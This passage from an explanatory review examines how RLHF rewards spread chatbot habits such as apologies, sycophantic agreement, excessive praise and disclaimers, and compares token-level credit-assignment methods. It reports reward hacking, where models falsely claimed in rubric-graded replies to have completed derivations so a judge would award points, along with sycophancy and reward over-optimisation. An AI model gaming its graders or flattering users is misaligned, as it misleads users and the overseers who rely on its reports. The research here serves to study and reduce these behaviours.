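After training, Jaques and colleagues noticed that the chatbots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, so they drew up lists of phrases to measure the change. The politeness list included "I'm sorry", "thanks" and "have a great day", and the supportive list included "you're right" and "you're not alone". Because the lists were written after training, the reward contained no bonus for any phrase on them. However, the measure of the chatbot's own sentiment could have rewarded many of them indirectly, especially cheerful words such as "happy" and "excited".

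An earlier version of the work, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019), describes rewards for users' sentiment and laughter, longer conversations, similarity to the user's message and asking questions. None of these rewarded the chatbot's own sentiment, yet the same shift in language appeared. In the 2020 study, chatbots trained only to make users laugh became extremely supportive and cheerful. Polite phrases can evidently spread because people respond well to them, even when no part of the reward measures them.

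In one conversation from the 2019 study, the chatbot's needless apology drew a compliment. The chatbot wrote, "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think," and the user answered, "don't be sorry, you did a good job." A reward for positive sentiment in the user's response would score this compliment highly.

The KL penalty influenced which habits the chatbots developed. Without it, a chatbot asked a question in every message and used all 30 available tokens, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?" The penalty discouraged such unnatural text. Polite phrases were already likely under the original model, so the chatbots could use them to earn reward with little penalty.

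In the 2020 study, participants rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The original language model's total score averaged 16.0, while the two chatbots trained with the KL penalty averaged 12.2 and 11.3. These two drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users despite their lower ratings, which is reward over-optimisation. They also repeated themselves more, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of training data. The studies have no version trained with equal credit for every word, so they can't show whether word-level values made the polite phrases more common.

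### How much the beginning of a reply reveals

A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" combines an apology with a decision, and some rewards discourage it while others encourage it. Han and colleagues found that the heart reward model sometimes penalised even valid refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the penalty. A safety reward favours the decision to refuse harmful requests, but if a model usually apologises when it refuses, apologies become more common too.

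The position of the apology also matters. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of each reply a model must be trained on to learn what people prefer. They cut the replies in three collections of preferred and rejected pairs to their first half, 40%, third or quarter. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. They also used DPO to train a Llama model on shortened pairs from one collection, Skywork, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a baseline model's.

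| Part of each reply kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

The middle columns show each reward model's accuracy. Removing the second half of every reply caused almost no loss of accuracy, and it raised accuracy considerably in the RLHFlow collection. Qi and colleagues suggest that the later text adds noise. They found a similar result for replies written by people, where accuracy was 70.1% with full replies and 70.6% with first halves, so the effect isn't limited to machine-written text.

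However, "early" covers more than the first few words. The Llama model won 21.5% of comparisons before any of this training, so training on first quarters gave no benefit. The first 40% of a 300-token reply is 120 tokens, far more than an opening apology.

Refusals may be recognizable earlier in the text than other kinds of reply. RewardBench includes safety comparisons, many of which involve refusals. The Skywork reward model was 82.2% accurate on these when trained on full replies and 80.3% accurate when trained on only the first quarter of each reply. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell much further, from 80.7% to 59.8%. With the UltraFeedback and RLHFlow collections, however, accuracy on safety fell by six to seven points. The study did not examine refusal phrases separately.

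Qi and colleagues also compared a finished DPO model's next-token probabilities with those of the supervised model it started from. The KL divergence was largest at the beginning of the reply and shrank as the reply went on. They then had the DPO model write only the first part of each reply and the supervised model finish it. In a variant, the DPO model wrote a token only where the two models' predictions differed by more than a set threshold. Both methods achieved higher reward for the same total KL divergence than blending the two models at every token. The supervised model could apparently continue a reply well once the DPO model had started it.

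### Why training changes the opening most

The opening of a reply matters because each token a model writes depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a model opens 10% of its replies to harmful requests with "I'm sorry, but", refuses in 95% of those replies, and never refuses otherwise. It then refuses 9.5% of the time. If it used the opening in 90% of replies, it would refuse 85.5% of the time. If it instead kept the opening at 10% but always refused after it, refusals would rise only to 10%. A reward for refusing can therefore achieve most of its effect by making the opening more likely.

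Training also makes larger updates at the opening of a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a model has begun a refusal, it already predicts much of the rest with confidence, so training has little left to change there. This fits the earlier finding that tokens to which the model already assigns high probability get much smaller gradients.

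*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a further reason: early tokens affect all later predictions, so the parameters that produce them receive a learning signal from many parts of the reply. A late token contributes little beyond its own prediction.

All of this can happen when every token has the same reward, so finding that training mostly changed "I'm sorry, but" is not evidence of a token-level reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single score for the whole reply can let a few patterns dominate training, and an apologetic opening could be one of them.

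Changing the format of the reply can shift where training has the most effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The difference between the trained and untrained models then spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. A developer who wants fewer stock apologies could use a similar format, so that the model learns to decide whether to refuse before it words the refusal.

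Disclaimers can open or close a reply, and their position should affect how they spread. "I'm not a doctor, but" comes at the start, so it can influence the rest of the answer and would remain if the training pairs were shortened. "Please consult a professional" usually comes at the end, where shortening would remove it. Training on only the first halves of replies might therefore stop rewarding closing disclaimers without changing the reward for opening ones. None of these studies counted disclaimers, so this is only a prediction. A developer could test it by training one model on full replies and another on first halves, then counting both kinds of disclaimer in the models' replies.

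## Praise and agreement

Praising a user too much and agreeing with a user's false belief both count as sycophancy, so people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Most research into the causes of sycophancy has measured agreement rather than praise such as "Great question!"

### Separate directions for praise and agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether language models represent praise and agreement separately. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly. A reply counted as sycophantic agreement if it repeated a user's false claim that 18 − 12 was 5, and as genuine agreement if it repeated a user's correct answer of 6. The researchers also added exaggerated compliments such as "You are fantastic" to some replies, varying the wording so that no single word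 would identify them.

For each behaviour, they averaged the hidden states of replies with it and subtracted the average for replies without it:

$$w = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{with}}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{without}}).$$

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of hidden states. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction's cosine similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

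A direction can distinguish two sets of texts without influencing what the model writes. To check, the researchers added each direction to the hidden states while the model was answering and measured how often each behaviour appeared. These are the average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction added | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
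| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Each direction mostly affected only its corresponding behaviour, though the praise direction was less selective in Llama. The evidence on praise is narrower than that on agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the compliments themselves, did not distinguish deserved from undeserved praise, and had no realistic test set for flattery.

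A method that stops a model from accepting false claims may therefore have no effect on its compliments. But praise and agreement can share a cause even if their directions are separate. If annotators prefer replies that praise or agree with the user, one reward can increase both.

### Evidence that rewards favour agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer it. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

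OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals during training. OpenAI's account is useful because the company knows how it trained the model, but it doesn't isolate the signal's effect as a controlled experiment would. A signal that tracks how pleased users are with a reply could favour praise, agreement or both. The explanation is also about what the reward favoured, so it would apply equally if training scored each reply as a whole rather than each token.

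Shapira and colleagues directly measured the preference for agreement in three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a collection of factual questions in which the user pressures the model to give a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges a previous answer with "Are you sure?"

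For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The reward gap is the average score of the first group minus that of the second. The supportive replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The three reward models gave similar results, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

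On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward favoured correcting the user. By the amplification theorem, weak optimisation should reduce agreement on these prompts and increase it on the rest. Whether agreement rises overall depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how often the model already agreed.

The researchers tested the prediction with best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The change in a behaviour *g* is then exactly

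$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big),$$

where *U* is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the given one. As with the goodbyes in Meta's chatbot, selection spreads whatever the highest-scoring replies tend to contain.

In the experiment, agreement rose with *N* on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. Shapira and colleagues had measured the gaps on a different model's replies, so the prediction did not depend on the replies used to test it.

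They also compared a supervised Llama model with a version trained further with PPO, which was more sycophantic. The PPO model's name includes "segment-ppo", which suggests that its reward went to segments of text. The result may therefore bear on whether finer rewards amplify sycophancy, but the comparison has no version trained with one score per reply, so the increase could have come entirely from what the reward favoured.

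The measured gaps may also reflect tone. A model told to support the user probably sounds more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored those replies higher for their style. They did not control for length or for the strength of positive feeling. A cleaner test would score agreeing and correcting replies, each written with and without a compliment, to measure the rewards for praise and agreement separately.

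### When a preference for agreement becomes a reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If annotators slightly prefer the agreeing reply in many comparisons but strongly prefer the correcting one in a few, agreeing replies can earn a lower average reward even though annotators choose them more often.

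Suppose annotators prefer nine in ten agreeing replies to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. The average log-odds are

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09,$$

so the average reward slightly favours correction. Counting how often annotators choose agreement is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the reward gap.

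Shapira and colleagues suggest that the gap may depend on who rates the replies. People who compare replies to their own mistaken prompts may choose the reply that shares the mistake, whereas independent raters would be less likely to hold the same mistaken view. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

To prevent an increase in agreement, they would apply the deduction described earlier only to prompts that contain a false belief. They did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection.

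Agreement is often implicit, so it is hard to detect, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The deduction would also leave in place any habit of agreeing that the model had already learned from example replies.

### How much agreement comes before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that much of it does come earlier. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. For preference training after SFT, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, which gives every token in a reply equal weight, and SmolLM3 used a related method, APO.

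The study used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects. A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with the user's stated view, with 50% as the neutral point. ELEPHANT examines advice, and its score here averages measures of emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. All the figures are percentages:

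| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
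| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT version already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained version. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in these models. However, comparing scores as percentages of each other understates the importance of the later stages, because Tülu 3 already scored 72.1 on the opinion questions before SFT. DPO contributed 7.2 of the 19.9 points the model then gained by the end of preference training, or 36%.

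The largest increase after SFT came from a different kind of reward, based on whether a program can confirm that an answer meets the task's requirements. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained on these rewards in a final stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). During this stage, OLMo 3's score on the opinion questions rose from 81.8 to 93.5, and its agreement with users' political views alone rose from 75.2% to 93.0%. It also became more likely to abandon correct answers, but its ELEPHANT score fell slightly.

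SFT therefore accounts for only 8.0 of the 21.9 points that OLMo 3 gained on the opinion questions between its base and final versions. The results don't show what in the final stage caused the jump, and Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points in its own RLVR stage. The study is good evidence that preference training didn't cause most of the sycophancy, but weaker evidence that rewards in general didn't.

The ELEPHANT average in the table also excludes some measures that changed substantially, in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues tested the models on Reddit posts in which other users had judged the author to be in the wrong. After DPO, the share of replies that avoided direct guidance rose from 65.8% to 83.9% in OLMo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% in Tülu 3. Acceptance of the author's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5% in OLMo 3. Avoiding direct guidance is similar to hedging, so preference training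 may have affected cautious wording more than the average suggests.

### Where the earlier habit came from

To look for the source, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's hidden states that corresponds to agreement with users' opinions, then scored the training data by how strongly it activated that direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three models, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. Each model's four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

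These scores probably do not measure sycophancy in the training data. A typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a maths problem about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, who weighs his cows. The reply sets out the calculation and does not flatter anyone or endorse an opinion. The researchers noticed that high-scoring datasets often contained named people and cheerful words.

Average scores are also a poor guide to the effect of DPO, which trains models on the difference between preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, the preferred replies scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones. If the direction represents sycophancy, the preference data pushed the models toward sycophancy, even though the benchmark scores often fell.

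Human preferences could also have affected the SFT data. Much of it came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned from human ratings to agree with users, the open models could have copied the habit from their replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. This process would resemble the goblin loop, except that the rewarded outputs would pass from one developer's model to another's.

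### Do these benchmarks count praise?

None of the three benchmarks counts compliments. SycEval and the opinion questions measure the position a model takes. ELEPHANT's validation measure comes closest, and it rose sharply with SFT. On open-ended requests for advice, 65% to 84% of the SFT models' replies validated the user emotionally, compared with 19% of replies by people. But a reply can validate users without praising them, as in "I understand why you feel that way."

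*Sycophantic Praise*, a later study by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), measures excessive praise itself. Its method first labels each sentence of praise by whether it concerns the person, the effort or the result, and rates its intensity. It then estimates how much praise the situation warrants. If *V* is the quality of the user's contribution and *E* is the quality one would expect from that user, both between 0 and 1, the warranted praise *W* and the excess *X* are

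$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1(V-E)\big), \qquad X = \max(0,\,P-W),$$

where *P* is the praise in the reply and the other parameters come from human judgements. "Great job" may suit a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, because *V* is well above *E*. For an engineer who solves the same sum, *W* is smaller and the same words can be excessive.

By this measure, praise was excessive in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude praised excessively in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning but only 0.3% of replies on chemistry. Part of this difference could come from length, because the method adds up praise across the whole reply and longer replies have more room for it.

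The measure ranked a randomly chosen excessive reply above an acceptable one about 92% of the time. ELEPHANT's measures did so about 76% of the time, so emotional validation is a related but noisy substitute for excessive praise. The standard for "excessive" is also partly the researchers' own. Two experienced teachers who judged the replies independently agreed only moderately with the researchers (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

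The rates describe finished models, so they don't show which stage of training produced the compliments. The versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from after each stage are public, so applying the same measure to them would show this. Until someone does that, the finding that most sycophancy appears before preference training applies to agreement and validation, and may not apply to compliments like "Great question!" in these models' responses.

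### Compliments under rubric rewards

Developers who use rubrics have seen models compliment users and praise their own answers to raise their scores. If a rubric requires the derivation of a formula and a model writes that it has "fully derived" it, the judge model may accept the claim and award the points.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes this happening during reinforcement learning. The model increasingly claimed that its replies satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. To see how much these claims had inflated the scores, the researchers regraded the replies and told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone.

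Inflated scores also weaken the training signal. After 600 steps, all eight replies to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases. When the scores are identical, the rubric can't score a real derivation higher than a false claim of one, though other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, still can.

According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He and colleagues saw models write long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and proposed extra criteria to discourage it. Rubicon's developers, who trained their model with more than 10,000 rubrics, studied how it exploited its scores, including through sycophancy, and wrote "defence" rubrics that penalised those habits.

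The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with two such rules. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" The other forbids any sentence that explains why the reply is good or how it met the request. A broader criterion discourages unwarranted flattery anywhere in the reply.

*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Kimi K2 judged its own replies after Moonshot prepared it with preference data. If that data favoured compliments, the model could have learned to favour them when judging. An explicit rule can counteract this without new comparisons from annotators.

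The effect of such a rule depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier "Great question!" example, the opener mistakenly earned 0.3 points and appeared in 10% of replies before training. Deducting a full point would leave a net penalty of 0.7 points. At an optimisation strength of 5, the best policy would use the opener in 0.3% of replies. A rule about the opening alone would still allow the same compliment in the second sentence. The broader criterion covers that case, but the judge has to decide which praise is unwarranted.

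Developers usually combine a rubric's criteria into one score for the whole reply, so a penalty for opening praise also lowers the reward for a correct answer that follows. A developer could instead penalise only the opening tokens, since the rule already specifies where the fault is. Both methods change what the reward favours, but the rubric studies here do not compare them.

### The side effect on caution

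Moonshot's rules also discouraged honest caution. They classed disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" as self-assessment, and another criterion favoured clear, single answers. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K2 may therefore sometimes sound more certain than it should.

A uniform penalty on hedges can remove more justified hedges than unnecessary ones. Suppose a model hedges 80% of the answers it is unsure of and 10% of the answers it is sure of. With a penalty of 0.3 points and an optimisation strength of 5, those rates would fall to about 47% and 2%. The unnecessary hedges would nearly disappear, but the model would also give more than half of its uncertain answers without a hedge.

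Rubrics can also make cautious phrases more common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to things a reply had to contain. Criteria for safety advice, such as telling the user to consult a healthcare provider, carried 8.4% of the weight. A model could meet them by adding a stock disclaimer, even if it had not considered the risk.

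The judge that used the rubric preferred the newly trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. The new replies were more complete but less concise and less accurate. These figures concern the whole rubric, so they don't show how much the disclaimers contributed.

Moonshot's rules and the safety criteria have opposite effects on cautious wording, but both can reward or penalise a phrase without checking whether the caution is appropriate. A better criterion, though harder to judge than the presence of a phrase, would be whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on similar questions, or whether a safety warning addresses a risk in the user's situation.

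## Dividing a response's score among its tokens

A developer who has a reward model can reward individual tokens without having people label them. Several methods divide a reply's score among its tokens, or use the reward model to decide which tokens should change most. Supporters hope that this credits the words responsible for the score. But if the reward model overvalues an apology or a compliment, crediting those words precisely could help the policy learn to produce them.

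### Four methods

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score by attention. To produce a score at the last token, a reward model combines information from the earlier tokens, and its attention weights set how much comes from each. Attention Based Credit takes the weights from the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the reply. If *r* is the reply's score and α<sub>t</sub> is the weight of token *t*, the token receives

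$$r_t = \alpha_t\, r.$$

These token-level rewards add up to *r*, so the total and the best policy stay the same. Chan and colleagues also describe a version that gives these rewards in addition to the usual score at the end of the response. That doubles the total, which under a KL penalty has the same effect as doubling the optimisation strength. In their experiments, they avoid this by keeping the total constant.

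Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the fact that a reward model can produce a score at every token, not only the last. RED pays each token the change in score that it brings:

$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the token rewards add up to the reply's score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every reply to it, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. RED can also give a token a negative reward. Attention weights are never negative, so Attention Based Credit gives every token in a high-scoring reply a share of the reward, even a token that lowered the score.

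Zhong and colleagues' Reinforced Token Optimization, also from 2024, takes its rewards from a second policy. As Li and colleagues describe it, the developer first trains a policy with DPO, then uses it to reward tokens during PPO. The reward is a log-ratio:

$$r_t = c\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where *c* is a constant and π<sub>ref</sub> is the policy before DPO. A token earns reward if DPO made it more likely. The payments add up to the log-ratio for the whole reply, which in theory matches the preference score apart from scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. They need not add up to the score from a separate reward model.

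*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, from October 2026, leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly each token learns from it. The method, DATC, starts from GRPO's advantage *A* for the reply. For each token it computes two directions in the space of the policy's raw scores for possible next tokens. One, *g*<sub>t</sub>, is the direction that would raise the reward model's score. The other, *k*<sub>t</sub>, is the direction that makes the written token more likely. Their inner product measures how far the two agree, and sets the token's advantage:

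$$d_t = \langle g_t, k_t\rangle, \qquad \tilde A_t = A\,T\,\operatorname{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau).$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and τ controls how unequal the weights can become. The main experiments kept each weight between 1/4 and 4. The tokens' advantages all have the same sign as *A* and average to *A*. DATC therefore preserves the total advantage within a reply, but it doesn't divide the reward, and it doesn't have the same guarantee about the best policy.

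### An apology and a fix

Suppose a chatbot apologises and then gives a correct fix. The reward model scores the prompt alone at 0, the apology at 0.4 and the complete reply at 1.0. Its attention weights are 0.7 for the apology and 0.3 for the fix. If we treat each part as a single token, the payments are:

| Method | Apology | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score to every token, as in GRPO before it subtracts the group average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
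| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention Based Credit | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| RED | 0.4 | 0.6 |

RED gives the apology the least credit, exactly the amount the apology added to the score. Attention Based Credit gives the apology more than twice as much credit as the fix, because a reward model can attend heavily to a token that barely changes the score.

PPO also credits a token with rewards that arrive later. If it counted them in full, the apology would get 1.0 under an equal split, Attention Based Credit or RED, and only the fix's credit would differ. Suppose a wrong fix would have left the score at 0.4. RED would give 0.6 to the right fix and nothing to the wrong one. With the same attention weights, Attention Based Credit would give 0.3 to the right fix and 0.12 to the wrong one, a difference of 0.18. The other 0.42 of the 0.6 difference in score would go to the apology, which the model had already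 written. The policy would learn less about fixing the problem, even though the total was correct.

PPO usually gives less weight to later rewards. Li and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 per token. If the fix comes 50 tokens after the apology and the value network still predicts zero everywhere, only about 8% of the fix's reward reaches the apology. The apology then gets a credit of 0.08 in ordinary PPO, where the whole score arrives at the end, but 0.45 with RED and 0.72 with Attention Based Credit. Early in training, the policy could therefore learn much faster to open with an apology if the score is divided.

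The difference shrinks as the value network improves. Li and colleagues prove that if the network's estimates were exact, RED would give each token the same advantage that ordinary PPO gives it. Any lasting difference between the two must come from errors in those estimates or from the solution training happens to reach.

### The case for precise credit

These methods work best when the reward model correctly ignores filler. If the apology in the example had left the score at 0 and the fix had raised it to 1.0, GRPO would still have given the apology the full 1.0, while RED would have given it 0.

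Undeserved credit is common in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in solutions that a small Qwen model wrote during GRPO training and that earned above-average reward. At each checkpoint over the first 50 updates, these solutions contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens within marked errors, and GRPO rewarded all of them.

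Their remedy reduces the reward for tokens that are much less likely than is typical for the policy at that point. Average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks was 3.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO in both a 1.7-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter model. But the method wouldn't do much about verbal tics, because a stock phrase that the model uses all the time is not surprising and would keep its full credit.

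Papers on the methods that use a reward model also report gains. In Li and colleagues' question-answering test with the original LLaMA, the average reward was 1.46 with PPO and 3.48 with RED. GPT-4 preferred the RED model to the supervised one 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the PPO model. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* reports higher average scores than GRPO on all four of its measures in all four settings. The gain was largest for Qwen3-14B-Base, whose win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.4% to 49.6%. For the version of Qwen3-14B already trained to follow instructions, it rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%.

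Human evaluators also preferred DATC. Seven of them compared how four versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, each trained with a different method, replied to 120 prompts. DATC won on 65% of the prompts, GRPO on 17% and RED on 3%. The fourth, another method based on reward-model gradients, won on 15%.

RED's poor result shows how much these rankings depend on the setup. Attention Based Credit beat ordinary PPO in its own paper, but in the RED paper's question-answering test it did worse than PPO, while RED did better. In the DATC paper, RED won 13.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, far fewer than GRPO. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and a way of dividing the score that helps PPO may not help GRPO.

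It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from crediting the right words. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue test, the average reward during training was 5.78 with ordinary PPO, 6.44 with an equal split and 6.55 with Attention Based Credit. The equal split doesn't depend on which tokens matter, yet it produced about 86% of Attention Based Credit's gain over PPO. But on film reviews, the equal split did worse than ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards while keeping the total fixed, and RED still beat PPO. Spreading the reward across tokens seems to help PPO's value network learn, even when the division is inaccurate.

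GRPO has no value network, so which tokens get the credit should matter more than in methods that have one. Shuffling DATC's weights within each reply lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.6% to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%.

Uneven credit can also be worse than equal credit. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and several ways of weighting tokens. When the model wrote its single most likely answer, equal weights gave the highest accuracy, 62.0%, while weighting tokens by how surprising they were gave 52.0%. The test used one training run per method and 200 problems, so small differences between methods mean little.

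Three of the weightings, based on surprise, falling uncertainty and drift from the original model, concentrated credit on the equivalent of 5% to 7% of the tokens, or 10 to 14 tokens in a 200-token reply. If a few of those tokens belonged to a stock phrase, the phrase could receive a large share of the update. Lafuente-Mercado attributes the concentration to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters, so the concentration may not occur when developers train the whole model.

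### When the reward model overvalues a phrase

In the apology example, RED's 0.4 accurately reflects how much the apology raised the score, but the apology may not have deserved it. If apologies do nothing for the user, the whole 0.4 is a mistake, and RED assigns it to exactly the words that produced it. As the "Great question!" example showed, this reduces the noise from the rest of the reply, so the policy needs about a fifth as many samples to detect the mistaken bonus.

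RED may also introduce mistakes because it relies on scores for unfinished replies, while developers train reward models on complete ones. The reward RED gives the first token is essentially the score of a one-token reply minus the score of the prompt. This is close to what Christian and colleagues measured when they had reward models score every token in their vocabularies, and the results were often strange. A misleading early score doesn't change the total reward, since the rewards for later tokens offset it, but it can still affect training while the value network is inaccurate.

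Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The reply begins with "Yes", which receives the highest reward of any token. That seems reasonable when the user is right. But a reward model biased towards agreement could also give "Yes" a high reward when the user is wrong, before the reply contains any reason for agreeing.

Reinforced Token Optimization can pass a fault from the DPO policy to the next one. Suppose DPO raised the probability of "sorry" in a reply from 10% to 20%, and the probability of the correct temperature, "180", from 90% to 95%. The log-ratio reward for "sorry" would then be about 13 times the reward for "180". DPO may have made the apology more likely only because it appeared in the better replies. Qi and colleagues found that a DPO model differed most from the model it was trained from at the beginning of a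 reply, so much of this reward would probably go to openings, where apologies and compliments often appear.

DATC could amplify a phrase in a way the other methods don't. Suppose an overvalued compliment appears in one reply with an advantage of +1 and in another with an advantage of −1. Under GRPO, the two updates roughly cancel. DATC gives the compliment extra weight in the first reply, because making it more likely would raise the reward model's score, and less weight in the second, because making it less likely would lower the score. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the updates are +2 and −0.5, and the compliment gains 1.5 overall. Preserving the average advantage within each reply does not prevent this, because the gain comes from combining updates across replies.

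How common the phrase already is also matters. If the policy is choosing between a compliment with probability *p* and one alternative, and the reward model's gradient favours the compliment by an amount Δ, DATC's formula gives

$$d = \frac{2p(1-p)^2\Delta}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the spread of rewards that GRPO divides by. This is largest when *p* is one third. It is about half as large at 10% and almost zero at 99%. The extra credit would mostly go to compliments that the policy uses fairly often but not automatically.

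The examples in the DATC paper mostly show the method working as intended. It applied extra suppression to "Google" in a reply that inferred the name from a few initials, without enough evidence, and to "water" in a reply that listed "Tap water" among the factors supporting Amazon wildlife. The high weight on "accurately" in "or more accurately, Ancient Greece" is harder to interpret, because the word signals a correction and a model could learn to write "more accurately" without correcting anything.

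### Evidence on over-optimisation

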